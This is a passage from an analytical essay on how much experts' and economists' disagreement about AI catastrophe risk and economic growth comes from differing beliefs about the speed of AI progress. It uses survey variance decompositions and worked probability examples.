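| Jana | 2% | 1% | Rapid, for certain | 1% |
| Karl | 20% | 20% | Either | 20% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | | 1% |

The group's median overall risk is 1%, which is lower than both of its median conditional risks. With means instead of medians, the overall figure would equal the average of each person's own calculation of overall risk.

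The most serious limitation is that LEAP's scenarios stop at 2030. Two people can both assume slow progress until then and still disagree about how fast it will be afterwards. Suppose both think that AGI by 2060 would carry an 8% risk of catastrophe by 2100, and that the risk would otherwise be 0.5%. One gives AGI by 2060 an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. Their risk estimates given slow progress until 2030 are then 6.5% and 2%. The formula would attribute this difference to conditional risk, although they disagree only about speed. The debaters' median dates for AI displacing humans were about 400 years apart, so much of the 33-fold remainder could come from disagreement about speed after 2030.

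### What economists disagree about

Economists have the same argument about AI's effects on growth and jobs. The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, forecasters would mostly agree about these effects if they agreed about how capable AI would become.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey that took people about eight hours. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like LEAP's. They also forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first without assuming any scenario and then under each one. The median economist expected the economy to grow 2.0% a year to 2030 with slow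 progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid.

The researchers then measured how much of the variation in these forecasts came from disagreement about speed. For growth, they did this in four steps:

1. They fitted a bell curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, once with nothing assumed and once for rapid progress.
2. They worked out what each economist must expect if progress is not rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects growth of 4% if it happens and 2.6% overall, must expect 2.25% otherwise, since 20% × 4% + 80% × 2.25% = 2.6%. The researchers dropped answers that no bell curve could reconcile.
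3. They pooled the curves. This is like picking a scenario at random according to the economists' average probabilities, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve, and repeating the draw many times. The resulting growth rates have a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points.
4. They divided the variance, which is the square of that standard deviation, among four sources.

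The table shows the shares for growth and for labour force participation (the proportion of adults who have a job or are looking for one).

| Source of variation among economists | Growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
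| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty about the economy, whatever AI does, rather than from disagreement between economists. For growth in 2030, beliefs about speed account for about 2% of the disagreement, or 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 16.1). The share was below 4% for all five outcomes analysed and for both dates. The researchers conclude that economists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive soon. A simpler comparison supports this conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the others, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

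The 2% figure overstates the contrast, partly because variance uses squared distances. The standard deviation is about 0.6 points of growth for disagreement within scenarios and about 0.08 points for disagreement about rapid progress. The ratio is roughly seven to one in standard deviations, compared with 54 to one in variances.

The method also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, though the economists disagreed widely about which was more likely. The middle half of them gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. Since the median growth forecast is 0.6 points higher with moderate progress than with slow, this disagreement could easily produce a standard deviation of about 0.2 points in their forecasts. The method attributes that variation to disagreement about the economy. Counting it as disagreement about speed would raise speed's share from 2% to a little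 over 10%, and Cunningham's claim would still look wrong for these economists.

The economists' disagreement may not be mainly about *highly capable* AI. On average they gave rapid progress only a 14% chance, and about two thirds of the disagreement within scenarios is about growth if progress is slow or moderate. Some of it may have little to do with AI, since their written explanations also mention trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration.

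Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have pictured the same scenario differently. Someone who assumes rapid progress in thinking but not in robotics would expect less growth than someone who assumes both, and the method would again count this as disagreement about the economy. The researchers think the effect is small because the explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction, towards faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They also acknowledge that their sample may have missed people who expect the fastest progress, and that the historical data on the survey page may have kept everyone's forecasts close to past growth.

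### Whether the result carries over to catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe are much more sensitive to the speed of AI progress than forecasts of growth are, so the same disagreement about speed should matter more for catastrophe. The median LEAP expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, while the median economist's growth forecast for 2030 is about 1.7 times as high. Experts also disagree more about AI itself than economists do about growth. On LEAP's early questions, Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation to disagreement between experts, compared with about a sixth for economists' forecasts of growth.

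However, people also disagree far more about conditional risk than economists do about growth. Half of the economists put growth under rapid progress between 2.9% and 4.5%, whereas estimates of catastrophe often differ by a factor of a hundred or more. How much of the disagreement speed explains depends on how much conditional risks vary, as a rough calculation shows. When Karger and colleagues put a shorter version of their survey to LEAP in February 2026, the middle half of its experts gave rapid progress a chance of between 10% and 30%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 points. Multiplying that by the 8-point difference in risk between rapid and slow progress gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 points in overall risk from disagreement about speed. Speed would account for about a quarter of the disagreement if the experts' conditional risks have a standard deviation of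 2 points, but little more than 1% if it is 10 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries don't give that spread, but it is probably large, given that XPT forecasts of extinction caused by AI ranged from 0% to about 75%.

Speed would explain even less of a gap between groups whose speed beliefs are similar. In the economic survey, the average economist gave slow progress a 38.6% chance and rapid progress 14.0%, while the average superforecaster gave them 45.0% and 12.6%. If both accepted LEAP's conditional risks, with the 4.4% inferred earlier for moderate progress, their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 would be 4.3% and 4.0%. The economists are not specialists in AI risk, so this comparison is weak evidence about the XPT's experts in 2022. It does show that ordinary differences in speed beliefs are much smaller than the difference assumed in the extreme case behind the fivefold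 limit.

People in the two fields also give similar reasons for their disagreements. Economists disagree about how quickly companies would adopt AI and how governments would respond, and LEAP's panellists disagree about whether governments would act after a smaller disaster. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses a dispute over extinction between the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are exaggerated, and an opponent. It traces their disagreement to how the technology will behave and whether people could recover from its failures. Recovery is a matter of conditional risk, but the technology's behaviour is harder to classify because it includes whether AI will keep modifying and improving itself, which would also make progress faster. One dispute between two people is weak evidence, but it suggests that speed and danger may be harder to separate cleanly for catastrophe than for growth.

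### The data a similar study would need

Catastrophe would be easier to analyse than growth in one respect. It either happens or it doesn't, so a single probability describes what a person expects, and researchers wouldn't have to fit curves. They would need each person to estimate the probability of every scenario and the risk of catastrophe in it.

Calculating how much rapid progress adds to a group's average estimate of overall risk would require each member's answers, not just the group averages. Suppose one member puts the chance of rapid progress at 10% and the risk of catastrophe if it happens at 5%, and another puts them at 50% and 25%. By their own answers, rapid progress adds 0.5 percentage points to the first member's overall risk and 12.5 to the second's, an average of 6.5. Multiplying the group's average chance by its average risk gives 30% × 15%, or only 4.5 points.

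LEAP seems to have collected nearly all of this. The February 2026 survey asked for the probability of each scenario, and Wave 9, in May and June, asked for the risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has also published the experts' median estimate of the overall risk, which isn't conditional on any scenario. Researchers could use these answers to calculate each person's estimate of the risk under moderate progress. For example, a person might give slow progress a 30% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%. If they put the risk at 2% under slow progress, 10% under rapid progress and 5% overall, their estimate under moderate progress must be 4.8%. If they had instead put the overall risk at 2%, the calculated estimate would be negative, and researchers would have to ask them again or exclude their response.

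The Forecasting Research Institute can also link one person's answers across surveys, as it did for AI's impact, and in Wave 9 it calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk. In Wave 8, it asked when AGI and the rapid scenario would arrive, so researchers could separate people who expect slow progress only until 2030 from those who expect it to last. But the institute's summaries give mostly medians for whole groups, and they don't show how much of the disagreement about catastrophe is explained by expectations about speed.

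Such a study would still have two difficulties. Panellists gave their speed beliefs in February and their risk estimates three or four months later, after METR's result for Mythos had shown faster progress than most of them expected, so some of the risk estimates may not reflect the speed beliefs recorded in February. The researchers would also have to choose a scale for measuring disagreement about risk. In percentage points, a few people with estimates above 50% would account for most of the disagreement, and it would hardly matter whether everyone else said 0.01% or 1%. In log-odds, 0.01% is about as far from 1% as 1% is from 50%.
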